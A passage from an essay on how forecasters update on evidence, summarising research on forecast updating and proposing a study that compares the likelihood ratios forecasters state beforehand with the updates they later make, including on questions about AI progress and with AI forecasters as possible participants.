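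Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, attributes much of the success of well-known AI forecasters to taking trend lines seriously, even when the trends implied outcomes that sounded like science fiction. Forecasters could build a good record this way without judging individual pieces of evidence well, just as an intelligence analyst could by knowing how rarely governments start wars.

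The best-known research on updating comes from geopolitics. Atanasov and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from a four-year tournament. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while poor forecasters tended to repeat their first answer or make rare, large changes. A move from 40% to 43% implies a likelihood ratio of only 1.13, so the best forecasters apparently treated most news as weak evidence. That fits the movement test, in which geopolitical forecasters on average moved too much.

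Atanasov and colleagues found that forecasters who moved in small steps owed their advantage to better initial forecasts. Someone who starts near the right answer needs to move less, so people who make small updates about AI may not be good at judging evidence, and large updates are not necessarily mistakes.

### A test with questions that resolve

No published study seems to have compared likelihood ratios that forecasters stated in advance with the updates they later made. The closest are Phillips's comparison of newspaper editors' stated and implied ratios and the CIA's trials, in which analysts rated events that had already happened.

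Forecasters could run such a study on short-term questions. Each would need a hypothesis that resolves within a few months and an earlier event that might be evidence for it. For instance, the hypothesis might be that METR will measure a model above a certain task length by June, and the event might be that a particular company releases a new model by March. The study would go like this:

1. In January, forecasters give the probability of the hypothesis. At another time, among unrelated questions, they say how probable the event is if the hypothesis turns out true and if it turns out false.
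2. In March, once everyone knows whether the event happened, they give a new probability for the hypothesis without seeing their earlier answers.
3. A week later, they say how strong they think the evidence was.
4. In June, the hypothesis resolves and the researchers score every forecast.

Suppose a forecaster gives a hypothesis a 30% chance of being true, and says an event has an 80% chance of happening if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. The stated likelihood ratio is 2, so if the event happens, the forecaster should move to 46%. If they move to 60% instead, the implied ratio is 3.5. If they then say in the third step that the ratio was 3.5, they have probably worked backwards from their new probability, or changed their mind about the evidence when they saw it. Comparing these forecasters with a second group that never states ratios in advance would show whether stating them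 changes how people update.

Researchers could score the 46% and the 60%, along with the original 30%, against the June results, and do the same over many questions to see which number was better. They could also check the ratios directly. For example, forecasters might consider 200 pairs of questions, each with one question about a hypothesis and one about an event, and say that the event had a 60% chance if the hypothesis was true and a 20% chance if it was false, a ratio of 3. If the hypothesis came true in 80 pairs, and the event happened in 40 of those and in 36 of the other 120, the rates would be 50% and 30%. The observed ratio would be about 1.7, with a margin of error from roughly 1.2 to 2.4, so the forecasters would have overstated the strength of the evidence.

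That margin assumes the 200 pairs are independent. Questions about AI often aren't, because a year of unusually fast progress can resolve dozens of them in the same direction. The study would therefore need questions from several fields and several years. It would also need to include events that forecasters expect to be useless as evidence.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which meets every month, and the forecasting site Metaculus, which runs tournaments for people and AI systems, are suitable venues. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasters scored almost the same. AI forecasters would be convenient participants because researchers can ask one copy for the ratio and another for the new probability, so that neither answer influences the other. But a likelihood ratio compares two conditional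 forecasts, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists conditional forecasts first among the things AI has yet to show it can do. Results from AI systems also wouldn't show whether people work backwards.

Good results on questions like these would give only limited support to anyone's ratios about catastrophe. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* warns that skill at forecasting current events may not carry over to unprecedented long-term events. Nardo points out that even the best AI forecasters have a worse record on politics and the economy, which will increasingly shape what happens with AI. Bad results would be easier to interpret, because forecasters who misjudge evidence about next summer's models, despite getting feedback every few months, are unlikely to do better on catastrophe, where they have had no feedback.
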